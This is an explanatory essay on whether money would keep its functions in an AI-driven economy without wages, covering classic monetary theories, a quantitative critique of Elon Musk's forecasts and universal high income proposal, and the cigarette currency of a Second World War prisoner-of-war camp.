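# Money in an AI economy where labour income has disappeared

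## What money does, and where wages come in

Money is whatever people in an economy generally accept as payment, use to state prices, and hold to spend later. Nearly all money today is fiat money, which has no use of its own and which its issuer does not promise to convert into gold or any other good. Most households get their money by working. Economists call wages, salaries and self-employment earnings "labour income". In an ordinary month, households pay that income out to shops, landlords and tax offices, and a large part of it returns to households as pay.

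Artificial intelligence (AI) could break this circuit. If AI systems did nearly all the work that people now do for pay, labour income might shrink to very little or disappear. It is unclear whether such an economy would still use money, or what money would do in it. The answer depends largely on what one thinks money is for, which economists have debated for at least 150 years. They reached their main positions without considering machines that work unaided.

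### The three functions

Textbooks usually give money three functions. A medium of exchange is something people accept in payment because they expect to pass it on to others. A baker who takes a ten-euro note for bread has no use for the paper, but she knows the miller will take it from her. A unit of account is the unit in which people state prices, debts and budgets. A lease that sets the rent at 900 euros a month uses the euro this way, even if the tenant paints the house instead of paying. A store of value keeps its purchasing power over time. A fruit picker can save money she earns in August to buy heating oil in January, whereas peaches would spoil before then.

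One object often serves all three functions of money, but it need not. In *What is Money?*, A. Mitchell Innes (1913) pointed out that the Roman sesterce remained the official unit of account until the third century AD, hundreds of years after the mint had stopped coining it regularly. Land and houses store value, but hardly anyone buys groceries with them. So an economy without wages might keep one function of money and lose another.

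### Why trade without money is hard

The English economist William Stanley Jevons, in *Money and the Mechanism of Exchange* (1875), told the story of Mademoiselle Zélie, a singer from Paris who gave a concert in the Society Islands for a third of the receipts. Her share came to three pigs, twenty-three turkeys, forty-four chickens, five thousand coconuts, and some bananas, lemons and oranges. It might have brought four thousand francs at the Paris market, but coins were scarce on the islands and she could not eat it all, so the fruit was fed to the pigs and poultry.

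Her trouble was what Jevons called the want of a double coincidence. Barter needs two people who each have what the other wants, at the same time and place, and such pairs are rare. Jevons also pointed out that without a common measure, every good has a rate of exchange against every other, so a market with 100 goods has 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 rates to keep consistent. If traders quote everything in one of the goods, they need only 99. His third difficulty was that some goods cannot be divided, so a tailor cannot cut up a coat to buy a loaf.

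Jevons also noted that people advertised swaps in a London newspaper, *The Exchange and Mart*, and he accepted that printing could to some degree bring about the coincidence of wants. Better matching therefore eases the first difficulty but not the other two.

The Austrian economist Carl Menger argued in *On the Origins of Money* (1892) that money could emerge from barter without anyone deciding on it. He began with a case where A wants something of B's, B wants something of C's, and C wants something of A's, so no two of them can trade directly. They can get around this because some goods are easier to sell than others. The owner of corn or cotton can sell almost any amount at close to the going price, whereas the owner of astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts who has to sell today will get a poor price. So a trader with goods that are hard to sell benefits from swapping them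 for something more saleable, even if he does not want it, because he can then more easily trade for what he does want. A few shrewd traders discover this and others copy them. Each person who accepts the saleable good for this reason makes it more saleable still, until everyone takes it. Gold and silver became money because many people wanted them and because they last and are easy to divide and carry. On Menger's account, the state came later and improved money through coinage.

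Neither man's argument depends on wages. The difficulties Jevons described arise wherever owners of different things want to trade, so they would arise even between two companies run entirely by machines.

### Money as a record of gifts

The barter story leaves out that the people in it must in some sense be strangers. The American monetary theorist Neil Wallace, in *The mechanism design approach to monetary theory*, asked whether the story applies to two people in a family, a small Amish community or a small kibbutz. They also often want things at different times, but they manage without coins because they remember what each other has done.

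Narayana Kocherlakota turned this idea into a theorem in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money* (1998). In his example, John has apples and wants bananas, Paul wants apples but has no bananas, and George has bananas. With money, Paul buys John's apples, and John uses the money to buy George's bananas.

In terms of goods alone, John gave apples to Paul and George gave bananas to John. The money let George know that John had already made a gift to someone else. Now suppose there is no money, but everyone knows the full history of who has given what to whom. George can keep an imaginary balance for John, which goes up when John gives and down when he receives, and treat a high balance as he used to treat a full purse.

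An economy can rely on gifts only if people lose something by withholding them. In the simplest of Kocherlakota's models, people live for two periods and have goods only when they are young. In the version with money, the young sell some of their goods to the old for the whole stock of money, then spend that money when they are old themselves. *Money Is Memory* (Dentler, 2026), a set of lecture notes on the theorem, describes the version without money, in which a public record marks each old person as good or bad. A young person gives a good old person the same amount she would have sold for money. If she refuses, the record marks her as bad and she gets nothing in old age. She therefore chooses between consuming everything now and nothing later, or some now and some later. She had the same choice when there was money and preferred to consume some in each period, so she makes the gift.

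The argument also holds in other standard models. Kocherlakota concluded that people with a complete public record can reach any allocation of goods that they could reach with money, and that money is a way of keeping such a record. He thought the three textbook functions describe money without explaining why anyone needs it.

A full record can do even better than money. In another of Dentler's models, French producers make wine and want cigarettes, Greek producers make cigarettes and want paper, and Swedish producers make paper and want wine. They meet in random pairs. Producing a good lowers a person's welfare by 0.2, and consuming the right one raises it by 1. With money, a trade happens only if the buyer has a coin and the seller does not. With a full record, everyone can produce for anyone who wants the good, under the threat that one refusal ends all giving. If people value the next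 period at 0.7 of the present one, expected lifetime welfare is 0.41 for those who start with a coin, 0.03 for those who start without one, and 0.89 for everybody under the record. Some of that gap comes from the model's rule that nobody may hold more than one coin, so the exact figures should not be taken too seriously. The rest comes from a real limit of money, which can only reward people for what they have already done.

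The theorem's conditions matter for anyone who hopes to replace money with a database. Kocherlakota assumed that neither economy had outside enforcement. If a court could compel the right transfers, neither money nor memory would improve the outcome, and tokens would look more like bonds than money. Everyone must also know the history of everyone else, including people they have never met. Araujo and Camargo, in *Money versus memory*, weakened this requirement and found that a record of a person's own very recent past can be enough, so long as it includes the person's opportunities to trade. If the record omits those opportunities, money can be needed again, presumably because someone who shirked then looks the same as someone who met no customers.

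Fixed private traits cause a different problem, because a full record of purchases can reveal them. Kocherlakota's example is someone with an inherited disposition to heart disease who wants health insurance. An insurer that could see every medical purchase might work out the risk and refuse cover. The money someone holds reveals far less, so here money supports insurance that the full record would rule out. Private facts that change at random from one period to the next do not cause this problem.

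Wallace (2014), in *Optima in heterogeneous-agent monetary economies*, concluded that money is useful only when there is a double-coincidence problem and people don't fully know what others have done in the past. Robinson Crusoe and Friday face a double-coincidence problem, but each knows what the other has done. Wallace also stressed that these conditions are far from sufficient. In his earlier paper, he inferred that improving monitoring is one route to an economy without cash.

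Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2018), in *Money is more than memory*, tested the equivalence between money and a record of past behaviour experimentally. Money removed the participants' incentive to free ride on one another, but the record did not. I don't think this refutes the theorem, which establishes only that the good outcome is possible when everyone has the record. An outcome in which nobody gives anything is also possible. The result does count against any plan that relies on a record alone to produce the good outcome.

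Kocherlakota did not discuss wages, but they fit this theory. The gift most people make to others is their work, and their wages are the record of it. An economy in which machines do the work therefore raises the question of what the record would contain for most people.

### Money as a creature of the state

On the record-keeping theory, people accept fiat money because they expect someone else to accept it after them. Dentler notes that if the last day were known, nobody would accept money on that day, so nobody would accept it the day before, and so on back to the present. On the state theory, money has value because the state accepts it, above all for taxes, so there is always someone who will take it.

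Its classic statement is *The State Theory of Money* by the German economist Georg Friedrich Knapp (1924), first published in German in 1905, which opens with the claim that money is "a creature of law". Knapp argued that a thing belongs to a country's money if the state's pay offices accept it when people make payments to them. He rejected the issuer as a test, because private banks issued notes that were plainly part of the system. He also rejected legal tender, the rule that creditors must accept a thing in payment, because no private creditor in the Germany of 1905 had to accept the government's Treasury notes.

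Innes described the mechanism. Medieval English kings often paid with tallies, notched sticks that the Exchequer split in two as a record of debt, with one half going to the creditor. Suppose the king gives the Earl of Warwick a tally for 500 marks. The king makes nothing for sale, but the earl still wants the tally because the king also imposes customs duties on importers and accepts tallies as payment. Importers must therefore sell goods or services to people who hold tallies. When an importer returns the tally to the Exchequer, the king's debt and the importer's debt cancel. In a second article, *The Credit Theory of Money*, Innes (1914) wrote that the tax "imparts to the obligation its 'value.'" He added that if a government issues more money than its taxes take back, that money will lose value.

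The theory has had a mixed reception. Ludwig von Mises, in *The Theory of Money and Credit*, called the idea of money as a creature of the state "clearly untenable". John Maynard Keynes (1914), in *What is Money?*, a review of Innes's first article, suspected a familiar fallacy in its theory of credit but thought its history was strong. He seems to have later found this literature worth reading, since the English translation of Knapp apparently appeared at his wish, according to Ehnts in *Knapp's The State Theory of Money and its reception*. Much later, the British economist Charles Goodhart (1998), in *The two concepts of money*, compared the state theory with Menger's kind of account and judged that the evidence favoured the state theory. Wray also took up this neglected theory in *The Neo-Chartalist Approach to Money*.

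The tax argument is fairly encouraging for an economy without wages, because it requires only that somebody owe taxes, and that could be a landowner or the owner of a data centre instead of a worker. To get the money, whoever owed the tax would have to sell something to the people the state had paid. The strong claim, that money needs taxes, is harder to defend, because some Gulf states have stable currencies and don't tax their residents' wages.

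### The equation MV = PY

Knowing that people will accept a currency does not tell us how much a unit of it will buy, and Knapp deliberately kept his theory apart from the study of prices. For that, economists start from the equation

M × V = P × Y

M is the stock of money. Y is real output, the quantity of goods and services that the economy produces in a year. P is the price level, the average price of those goods and services. It rises in inflation and falls in deflation. V is velocity, total spending on output in a year divided by M. The St. Louis Fed's *Money Velocity* page describes it as the number of times one dollar buys final goods and services.

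The right-hand side is the value of output in current money. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) estimated that current-dollar output grew at an annual rate of 5.1 percent in the last quarter of 2025, made up of 1.4 percent growth in real output and a 3.7 percent rise in the prices of what Americans bought. Money times velocity must have grown by the same amount, because V is defined to make the two sides equal. The equation is therefore true by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything without a further claim about how M or V behaves.

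In an economy with 100 coins, each spent on new goods 10 times a year, and an annual output of 500 loaves, a loaf costs 2 coins. If machines raise output to 5,000 loaves, while the number of coins and the rate at which they are spent stay the same, the price falls to 0.2 coins. If the central bank also issues another 900 coins, the price stays at 2. Abundance by itself lowers prices but does not make money useless.

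### What wages do now

Wages are the main way money reaches households. BEA's *Visual Essay* (2026) reports that Americans' personal income rose by 210.1 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2025, and that most of the increase was compensation for work, led by private wages. Households also receive interest, dividends, rents, pensions and benefits, but most people of working age get more from wages.

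How often people are paid also affects velocity. Someone who earns 36,000 dollars a year, receives it monthly and spends it evenly holds 1,500 dollars on average, so she turns that money over 24 times a year. Paid weekly, she would hold about 346 dollars and turn it over 104 times. If dividends, yearly grants or some other income replaced wages, velocity might change.

Tax revenue also depends on wages. Payroll taxes fall only on wages, wages make up most taxed income, and households pay much of their sales tax out of wages. In Innes's terms, workers are the people the state most regularly obliges to obtain its money. A government that lost wages as a tax base would have to tax profits, land, spending or machines instead.

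Wages also make up a large part of prices. If a bakery pays a worker 30 dollars an hour to make 60 loaves an hour, each loaf includes 50 cents of the baker's wages, and the costs of the flour, the oven and the delivery van include other people's wages. Without any wages, the loaf would still have a price, made up of land, energy, machine hire and whatever margin the owners could get. The price would rise and fall with those, and a central bank that watches pay settlements for signs of inflation would have to watch something else.

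### Zero wages, a zero labour share and no income

People who write about the end of work often confuse wages, the labour share and household income, which can change separately. A wage is the price of an hour of labour. The labour share is labour income as a fraction of all income in the economy. Household income is everything a household receives, including wages.

Suppose total income is 100 and workers get 60 of it, a labour share of 60 percent. Machines then raise total income to 10,000 while workers' pay doubles to 120. The labour share has fallen to 1.2 percent, yet every worker is better off. If total income keeps growing faster than pay, the share approaches zero without any wage falling. This is roughly what happens in the economist Pascual Restrepo's model of wages after AI can do all work. But if the wage is zero, the labour share must be zero too. The share can also vanish because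 people stop working, however much an hour of their work would earn.

People without wages can still have income. A pensioner shops without earning a wage, and every Alaskan who qualifies gets a yearly payment from the state's oil fund without having to work for it. Such payments can still fit the record-keeping theory of money, even though they credit people who have given nothing. The standard model of fiat money starts with a payment of this kind. Its first old generation receives the entire stock of money for free, and trade follows because the young want some of it.

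The role of money therefore depends on who has income and where it comes from. In an economy of a thousand households where ten own all the machines and the other 990 have no income, the ten can still trade with one another, quote prices and hold savings. Money keeps all three functions, but the other 990 households don't use it. If the government taxes the ten and pays the 990, all the households can buy goods again, even though nobody earns a wage.

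## Elon Musk's prediction that money will stop mattering

In the economy of a thousand households, people still use money after wages disappear. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, expects AI to go further and make money pointless for everybody. Others predicted this before him, but Musk gives a date, 2036, and has proposed what governments should do until then.

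### What Musk has said

Musk gave his reasons on an Indian podcast in November 2025 (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He describes money as an information system for allocating labour. A trillion dollars would be useless to a castaway on a desert island, he says, because the island has no labour to allocate. He argues that once AI and robots can satisfy all human needs, nobody will need money "as a database for labor allocation", and it "disappears as a concept". He also doubts that anyone can really store wealth. In his view, people accumulate numbers in a database, which let them influence what other people do. He thinks energy would remain as the "true currency", an idea the American Technocracy movement developed in the 1930s.

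At a technology conference on 11 March 2026 (Wallstreetcn, *Elon Musk's latest interview*, 2026), Musk predicted a "universal high income", which he described as "just issuing money to people" (transcript in Moonshots with Peter Diamandis, *Elon Musk*, 2026). He later posted that federal cheques were the best answer to unemployment caused by AI, and that they would not cause inflation because output would grow far faster than the money supply (quoted in Davis, *Elon Musk Lays Out 'the Best Way To Deal With Unemployment'*, 2026). In June he wrote that it would be better "to send money directly to the people from the Treasury" (The American Bazaar, 2026).

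In July, Elon Musk told The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, that "money won't matter in 2036" because robots would supply more than anyone could consume (*The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). When she asked what people without jobs would live on until then, he said the Treasury should send them cheques. She objected that this would cause inflation, and he answered that deflation would be the problem. He also said taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant".

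Musk combines the claims that nothing will be scarce, that prices will fall, that governments can pay everyone a high income out of new money, and that saving is pointless. *In 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* (Rogelberg, 2026) links to his remark that saving for retirement "won't matter". These claims don't fit together very well. A high income paid in dollars is worth something only if shops price goods in dollars and accept them, so a universal high income requires money. Falling prices also require that goods still have prices. And if prices fall quickly, cash buys more each year, which is a reason to save.

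The most charitable reading is that the cheques are for a transition period before the moneyless economy. Musk said roughly this to Minton Beddoes: "between now and then you'll need money, sure."

Musk's own figures imply a later date than 2036. In March he called a tenfold rise in output over ten years "a fairly comfortable prediction", and guessed that an economy a thousand times larger than today's would satisfy every want people can think of. At that growth rate, the economy would take thirty years to grow a thousandfold, reaching that size in 2056. To get there by 2036, output would have to double every year. A tenfold rise would bring world output to about 140,000 dollars a year per person, roughly one and a half times the current US level. Many Americans already live on more than 140,000 dollars a year and still use money.

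### What robots cannot multiply

Musk's castaway has no use for money because he is alone. Suppose ten people share the island, and the trees drop so many coconuts that nobody works. One person owns the only spring, another the only boat, and a third the only shady stretch of beach. They still have things to trade even though they have no labour to allocate, and they will run into the difficulties of barter that Jevons described.

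In October 2026, Fredrik NG Andersson, an economist at Lund University in Sweden, told Gudmundsson (2026) in *Kan AI utmana pengars betydelse?* that money is largely an answer to scarcity. Robots, he said, would end only part of that scarcity. His examples differ in kind, and some are more convincing than others.

Andersson says robots could perhaps build millions of homes but could not create unlimited land in central Stockholm, London or New York. This seems right, although people pay for central land partly because their jobs are nearby. Musk said on a podcast that nobody will have to live in a city for work. If so, city centres would lose some of their premium. Beachfront land would keep its premium, because people don't buy it to be near work.

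A Van Gogh is scarce for another reason. Even if a machine copied one exactly, the original would still cost more because people care which canvas he touched. That scarcity lasts only as long as people have this preference, but the preference has persisted despite posters and some very good forgeries, so it will probably last for a while.

Human time and attention also stay limited. AI might do most of what people now hire each other for, but it can't give a particular singer or friend more hours in the day. This limit matters only to the extent that people want that person and not just the service.

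Energy is the hardest case for Musk's prediction. The sun gives off far more than anyone could use, but at any given time the world has a limited number of solar panels, power lines and chips, and when one person uses them, others can't. Musk told The Economist that outside China, power and cooling now hold AI back slightly more than chips do. He hopes to remove that limit with data centres in space. Even so, demand might keep up with supply indefinitely. Hibbard (2012), in *The Singularity Will Not Eliminate Money*, argued that if people can add to their own intelligence by buying more "intelligent matter", at least some of them will want an unlimited amount. Unlike with food, there is no obvious limit to how much computing a person, a company or an army would want. Hibbard added that money would also still buy influence over public policy.

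Scarcity means that people need some way to settle who gets what, but not necessarily money. As Andersson puts it, someone has to decide. Royle (2025), in *Bad luck, six-figure earners*, raised the same question about "the larger home in the better location". A town could allocate its beach plots by lottery or queue, or leave the choice to a committee or an AI.

A lottery might be enough to allocate one scarce thing, but with hundreds, somebody who wins a beach plot will want to swap it for a painting and two good seats at the opera. That brings back the problem with barter, which is finding someone who has what you want and wants what you have. Musk recommends the Culture novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks as the best picture of the future he expects, where everybody has what they want and nobody uses money. But in one of the novels, *Look to Windward*, seats for a concert run short,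 and people start trading dinner invitations and favours for tickets.

### Where a price has no purpose

Musk has a much better case for goods that cost nothing to supply to one more person. If an online encyclopedia charged ten cents to read an article, someone who would get five cents' worth of use from it would stay away, and nobody would gain, because one more reading uses up nothing. A price is useful when it makes buyers consider what other people give up for their purchase, but when others give up nothing, it only turns people away.

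Charging for a good also has costs, such as meters, accounts and disputes. When a good becomes cheaper than charging for it, sellers often stop charging, as restaurants do with table salt. If robots made bread, shirts and bus rides as cheap as salt, sellers might well stop charging for those too, and ordinary households would no longer need money for most of what they now buy. People do get enough of particular things. When Musk's podcast host brought up diminishing marginal utility, the principle that each further unit of a good is worth less to its owner, Musk said that one marshmallow was plenty for him.

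Andersson agrees with much of this. He thinks the idea deserves to be taken seriously and accepts that digital services can be shared almost without limit. He mainly objects to the ten-year schedule, because he expects the spread of robots around the world, as well as law and politics, to lag behind the technology.

People who no longer spend money on bread can spend it on something else. Suppose 100 households together spend 1,000 coins a year, 700 on goods that robots could make and 300 on renting ten lakeside plots at 30 coins each. Robots then make the goods free. If the households still receive 1,000 coins a year and want nothing else that has a price, they will bid the rent up to 100 coins per plot. Money then buys fewer kinds of things, but it matters more to anyone who wants to live by the lake.

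### How far prices would fall

Musk told The Economist that inflation "is simply the ratio of money to goods and services" and called his conclusion a statement of fact. The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* objects to reducing prices to a ratio in this way. In the equation M × V = P × Y, prices (P) also depend on velocity (V), so Musk's rule works only if velocity is constant. In the first half of 2020, the velocity of M2, a broad measure of US money that consists mostly of cash and bank deposits, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 as households and firms held far more money than usual.

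If output grows tenfold in ten years, it grows by about 26 percent a year. If the money supply (M) and the velocity of money (V) stay fixed, prices fall by 90 percent over the decade, or about 21 percent a year. A basket of shopping that costs 100 dollars now would cost 10 dollars in 2036.

Such deflation would undermine another of Musk's predictions, that AI and robots are the only thing that can solve the US debt crisis. Fortune (2026) pointed out that deflation makes a debt heavier in real terms. If the money supply and velocity are fixed, GDP in dollars doesn't grow, however much output rises. If output grew tenfold in ten years, a government that owed 120 percent of GDP would still owe 120 percent, even if it had paid all the interest and borrowed nothing more. If the central bank instead created enough money to keep prices level, GDP in dollars would also grow tenfold and the same debt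 would shrink to 12 percent of GDP. Growth would therefore solve the debt problem only if Musk were wrong, or mostly wrong, about deflation.

Musk may well be wrong in his claim, made on a podcast, that governments won't be able to increase the money supply as fast as robots increase output. The US M2 money supply rose by more than a quarter in the year to February 2021, which is as fast as his forecast would require, and governments have increased the money supply much faster during hyperinflations. Musk himself told The Economist that the Treasury could create money in a database. The central bank would mostly determine whether prices fall.

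### How large a cheque new money could pay

Suppose the central bank does want stable prices. If output grows by 26 percent and velocity is fixed, the stock of money has to grow by 26 percent as well, and whoever issues the new money can spend it without raising prices. This is the sound part of Musk's proposal. The amount, as a share of GDP, is

growth of output × (M ÷ PY)

In round figures for 2026, US GDP is 32 trillion dollars and M2 is about 70 percent of that. New money could therefore pay for 0.26 × 0.70, or about 18 percent, of the previous year's GDP. Output is a quarter larger by the year people receive the cheques, so the same money is about 14 percent of that year's GDP.

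The Treasury could hardly collect all of this. Most of M2 consists of deposits at commercial banks, which banks create by crediting borrowers' accounts when they lend. For the government to hand out the entire increase, banks would have to stop adding to deposits by lending, just when firms wanted to finance an enormous number of robots. Central-bank money, which consists of banknotes and the balances that banks hold at the Federal Reserve, is only about 17 percent of GDP. Growth of 26 percent would let the Fed create new money worth about 4 percent of GDP a year. The Fed also pays interest on banks' balances, so creating this money would have some cost.

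The United States has about 340 million residents, so its GDP is about 94,000 dollars per resident. The table assumes Musk's growth rate, stable prices, a constant population and fixed ratios of money to GDP. All amounts are in dollars per resident per year.

| Year | Output | Cheque from all new M2 | Cheque from new central-bank money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 118,000 | 17,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 297,000 | 43,000 | 10,000 |
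| 8 | 593,000 | 85,000 | 21,000 |
| 10 | 940,000 | 135,000 | 33,000 |

If a high income means 75,000 dollars for every resident, including children, it would cost 25.5 trillion dollars a year, or about 80 percent of today's GDP. Even if the Treasury captured every new dollar of M2, the new money would cover less than a quarter of the cost in the first year, though it would cover all of it by the eighth. New central-bank money alone would not cover half of the cost by the tenth year.

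Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who has advised India's finance ministry, wrote that a universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", as Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* reported. At ordinary growth rates he is about right, though a government paying in its own currency would face inflation before bankruptcy. If output grew by 2 percent a year, new M2 would pay for only 1.4 percent of GDP, about 1,300 dollars per resident. Musk's scheme therefore depends on the growth forecast. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist calls the claim that it would not cause inflation possible but wishful, which is a fair objection. He says nobody can count on it year after year, and expects that governments will have to tax wealthier people to limit how much those people spend.

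Musk's forecast that money will stop mattering makes the problem worse. He expects AI and robots to "run out of things to do for the humans". When they do, output for people will stop growing. An economy that isn't growing needs no new money at stable prices, so the cheque would fall to zero just as abundance arrived. The cheque also depends on people wanting to hold money, so printing can pay for a high income only while money still matters a good deal. If people cut their holdings from 70 to 35 percent of GDP over the decade, new M2 in the tenth year would be worth about 5 percent of GDP instead of 14.

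### Who gets the rest

Even on the generous assumption, the cheques would pay out at most 18 percent of output. In an economy without labour income, the rest would go to the owners of machines, land and energy, unless a government taxed them. Workers in the United States now get more than half of all income as pay, so cheques worth 14 to 18 percent would replace perhaps a third of that share.

How much this matters depends on what people want to buy. Someone with 135,000 dollars a year in an economy full of robots could buy nearly everything robots make. People who own robots would still outbid her for a beach plot, and probably for opera seats. If people by then use money mainly to buy scarce things, her share of total income will matter more than the amount she receives.

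Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and an early investor in OpenAI, replied to Musk that money won't matter in 2036 "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked* that Khosla had argued in a 2024 essay that AI could let a small elite thrive while everyone else faced economic instability, and that the outcome would depend on whether elected officials were willing to redistribute. Khosla favours a universal basic income, a regular payment to every resident without conditions. Lichtenberg also notes that both men have large financial stakes in AI. Khosla's condition seems to me correct but incomplete. Even if politics gave everyone a share of the abundance, people would still need some way to divide what isn't abundant.

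Andersson was reminded of Karl Marx, who also imagined a society in which markets and money would lose their function. Marx expected this to follow from common ownership, with production organised according to need, whereas Musk expects private companies to bring it about by accumulating robots. Andersson doubts that money will soon disappear by either route, but he thinks the two have another point in common: when the capacity to produce changes radically, the question of who gets a share changes too. He says technology can make a society much richer but can't determine how the wealth is divided.

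Musk is vague about that division. Asked whether he should pay more tax to fund transfers, he said that he already pays a great deal, will probably pay "many trillions" in the end, and is fine with that. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*, that she worries the owners who win from AI will ask afterwards why they should have to pay for other people's problems. When Diamandis asked Musk in January 2026 how to get universal high income instead of social unrest, Musk predicted both, saying that so much change would frighten people, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2026).

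## Cigarette money in a prisoner-of-war camp, 1943 to 1945

Musk expects people to receive most of what they need without working for it. Thousands of British officers lived that way, on much less, in prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War. One of them was Richard Radford, who was captured in Libya in 1942. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945), published a few months after his release, describes the markets he traded in, first in Italy and then, from the autumn of 1943, in Germany.

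His camps held between 1,200 and 2,500 men. The Germans did not pay officers for work. According to an account in the New Zealand archive NZETC, enlisted men in other camps had to work for camp money with no real value. The officers lived on German rations and, above all, on Red Cross parcels of tinned milk, tinned corned beef, jam, butter, biscuits, chocolate, sugar and cigarettes. Everybody got the same rations and Red Cross parcels. Private parcels varied more, because some families sent more and the post was unreliable. German marks existed, but the canteen sold so little that the men used them only for gambling debts.

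### From gifts to prices in cigarettes

At first the men gave each other food and cigarettes. They soon began to swap instead, because everyone had the same small supply and a gift left the giver short. Typically, a non-smoker would trade a friend his cigarettes for a chocolate ration. In the Italian transit camp, people told of a padre who set out with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a complete food parcel, plus the cheese and cigarettes. Such a profit was possible because the men seldom visited other huts, so prices differed from place to place.

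Within a month, in a permanent camp, traders were quoting all prices in cigarettes. At first, sellers walked through the huts calling out offers such as "cheese for seven". Later, an Exchange and Mart notice board in each hut replaced them, listing what each man wanted and offered. Barter continued, but the boards mainly encouraged the use of cigarettes as money by making prices known throughout the camp. Even non-smokers would then sell for cigarettes, confident that they could spend them later. From then on the cigarette was a medium of exchange as well as a unit of account.

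The permanent camps in Germany set up a non-profit shop under the senior British officer. People left goods there for sale at fixed prices, and the shop accepted only cigarettes as payment. A shirt cost about 80 cigarettes, more than three weeks' ration when the Red Cross was sending each man 25 a week.

Prisoners at Stalag Luft III, a camp for airmen, had a similar system that used no token. *Camp Life*, a history of the camp, describes an exchange called Foodacco, which credited a prisoner with 40 points for his jam, charged him 30 for chocolate and left 10 in his account. This is close to Kocherlakota's record of past trades. It worked because one office handled both sides of every trade, whereas two men who had never met could trade using cigarettes.

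### Why equal parcels led to trade

The Red Cross could send the men equal parcels, but their tastes still differed. Suppose two men each receive 25 cigarettes and a bar of chocolate, and only one of them smokes. The smoker would give up his chocolate for a few more cigarettes, and the other man has no use for cigarettes except to trade them. Any swap between them leaves both better off, though the camp contains the same goods as before. Equal incomes don't remove this reason to trade, and might even strengthen it, since the men have no say in what goes into a standard parcel.

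Tastes also changed with the weather and with new inventions. In hot weather, cocoa became cheaper and soap became more expensive. Prisoners learned to turn raisins and sugar into a strong liquor, which permanently affected the price of dried fruit. Tea was hard to sell in Italy but sold easily in Germany, where the men had built electric immersion heaters.

The prisoners also differed in how long they could wait. The Germans issued bread on Mondays and Thursdays, and by the evening before an issue the price of a ration had risen from seven cigarettes to eight. One man always saved a ration to sell then. Treacle might cost four cigarettes now or five if the buyer paid next week, a weekly interest rate of 25 percent. A trader called Sam paid early in the week for sugar that his customers would receive on Saturday. He went out of business after the price of treacle fell while he held a lot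 of it and an unexpected delivery of parcels then upset prices again.

Radford noted that a market had arisen "without labour or production", and found this hard to reconcile with the labour theory of value, which holds that a good's price depends on the work needed to make it. A defender of the theory could answer that it applies to goods people can make more of, and the prisoners could not make more of theirs. His observation matters more for wages, because prices formed and people used money although nobody had earned the goods or the currency.

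Some prisoners also earned cigarettes by working. Laundrymen charged two cigarettes a garment, and a good pastel portrait cost thirty. One man ran a coffee stall at two cigarettes a cup, hired others to gather fuel and tend the fire, and for a time had a chartered accountant, before he failed owing several hundred cigarettes. These earnings were small compared with the weekly issue. If machines had washed the clothes, the laundrymen would have lost their work, but smokers and non-smokers would still have had reason to trade with each other.

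Trading also made the men unequal. One dealer started with about 50 cigarettes, bought rations on issue days, sold them just before the next issue, and smoked steadily on the profits. Another spoke Urdu and traded between the Indian and British prisoners. The economist Frances Woolley thinks smoking was perhaps the most serious source of inequality, because heavy smokers sold food they needed. After several of them became malnourished, the camp temporarily banned all trade in German rations.

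### A currency that people smoked

Cigarettes were uniform, fairly durable and a convenient size. Their main fault as money was that prisoners also smoked them. While the Red Cross issue of 25 or 50 a week per man arrived regularly, the currency worked very well. When it stopped, smokers used up the stock, prices fell, and a larger share of the remaining trade was barter. Then a quarterly delivery might bring several hundred thousand cigarettes within a fortnight, and prices soared. In a camp of 2,000 men, 300,000 cigarettes would be 150 each, or three to six weeks' issue.

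In August 1944 the supplies of food parcels and cigarettes both fell by half, and food prices fell a little. The prisoners had expected prices to stay the same, as the equation MV = PY seems to predict when money and goods both halve. Prices fell because smokers cut back on cigarettes less readily than on food. Suppose the men had been receiving 100,000 cigarettes a week and smoking 60,000, which left 40,000 for trade. If the supply drops to 50,000 and they still smoke 40,000, only 10,000 are left. The money available for trade has fallen by three quarters and the food by half.

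Expectations also affected prices. One morning in March 1945, a rumour spread that parcels and cigarettes had arrived. Within ten minutes Radford sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes, though he had previously failed to get three for it. By ten o'clock the camp knew the rumour was false, and nobody would pay even two.

Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, also held in the camp. Cigarettes of every brand had the same value in trade, so people smoked the good brands and spent the poor ones. The Red Cross sometimes sent pipe tobacco instead, counting an ounce as 25 cigarettes, and traders used the same rate. But an ounce made 30 hand-rolled cigarettes, so men began breaking up factory-made cigarettes to re-roll them thinner, and factory-made ones almost vanished from trade. Sellers then had to inspect every cigarette and refuse the thin ones or ask for extra, which made cigarettes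 much less convenient as money.

*Cigarette Money* (2001), in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, models how a good that people consume can become money. The good's value in trade depends on its value in use in some of the model's equilibria but not in others. Radford's camp looks like the first case, since the need to smoke drove most of the price swings.

### The Bully Mark

Around D-Day, in June 1944, food and cigarettes were plentiful and the camp's entertainments committee opened a restaurant with a band. The restaurant needed a steady supply of food from prisoners, and its organisers feared that a cigarette shortage would ruin it. So the restaurant and the shop issued paper notes called Bully Marks. The shop paid for food in notes, and both places accepted notes and cigarettes equally. Food backed every note in full. The organisers could not issue more notes than they had food to cover,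 as a normal bank might, because they expected the camp to break up soon and every holder to want his food at once. Dentler's argument that nobody accepts money on a known last day applied to these notes, and backing them was the only way round it.

A Bully Mark was at first worth one cigarette, and for a short time it seemed it might replace the cigarette as money. After the cuts in August and an air raid on the camp, the restaurant closed for a while. People became unwilling to exchange scarce food for paper that bought snacks and tea. The note's value fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and kept falling until only the restaurant would take it.

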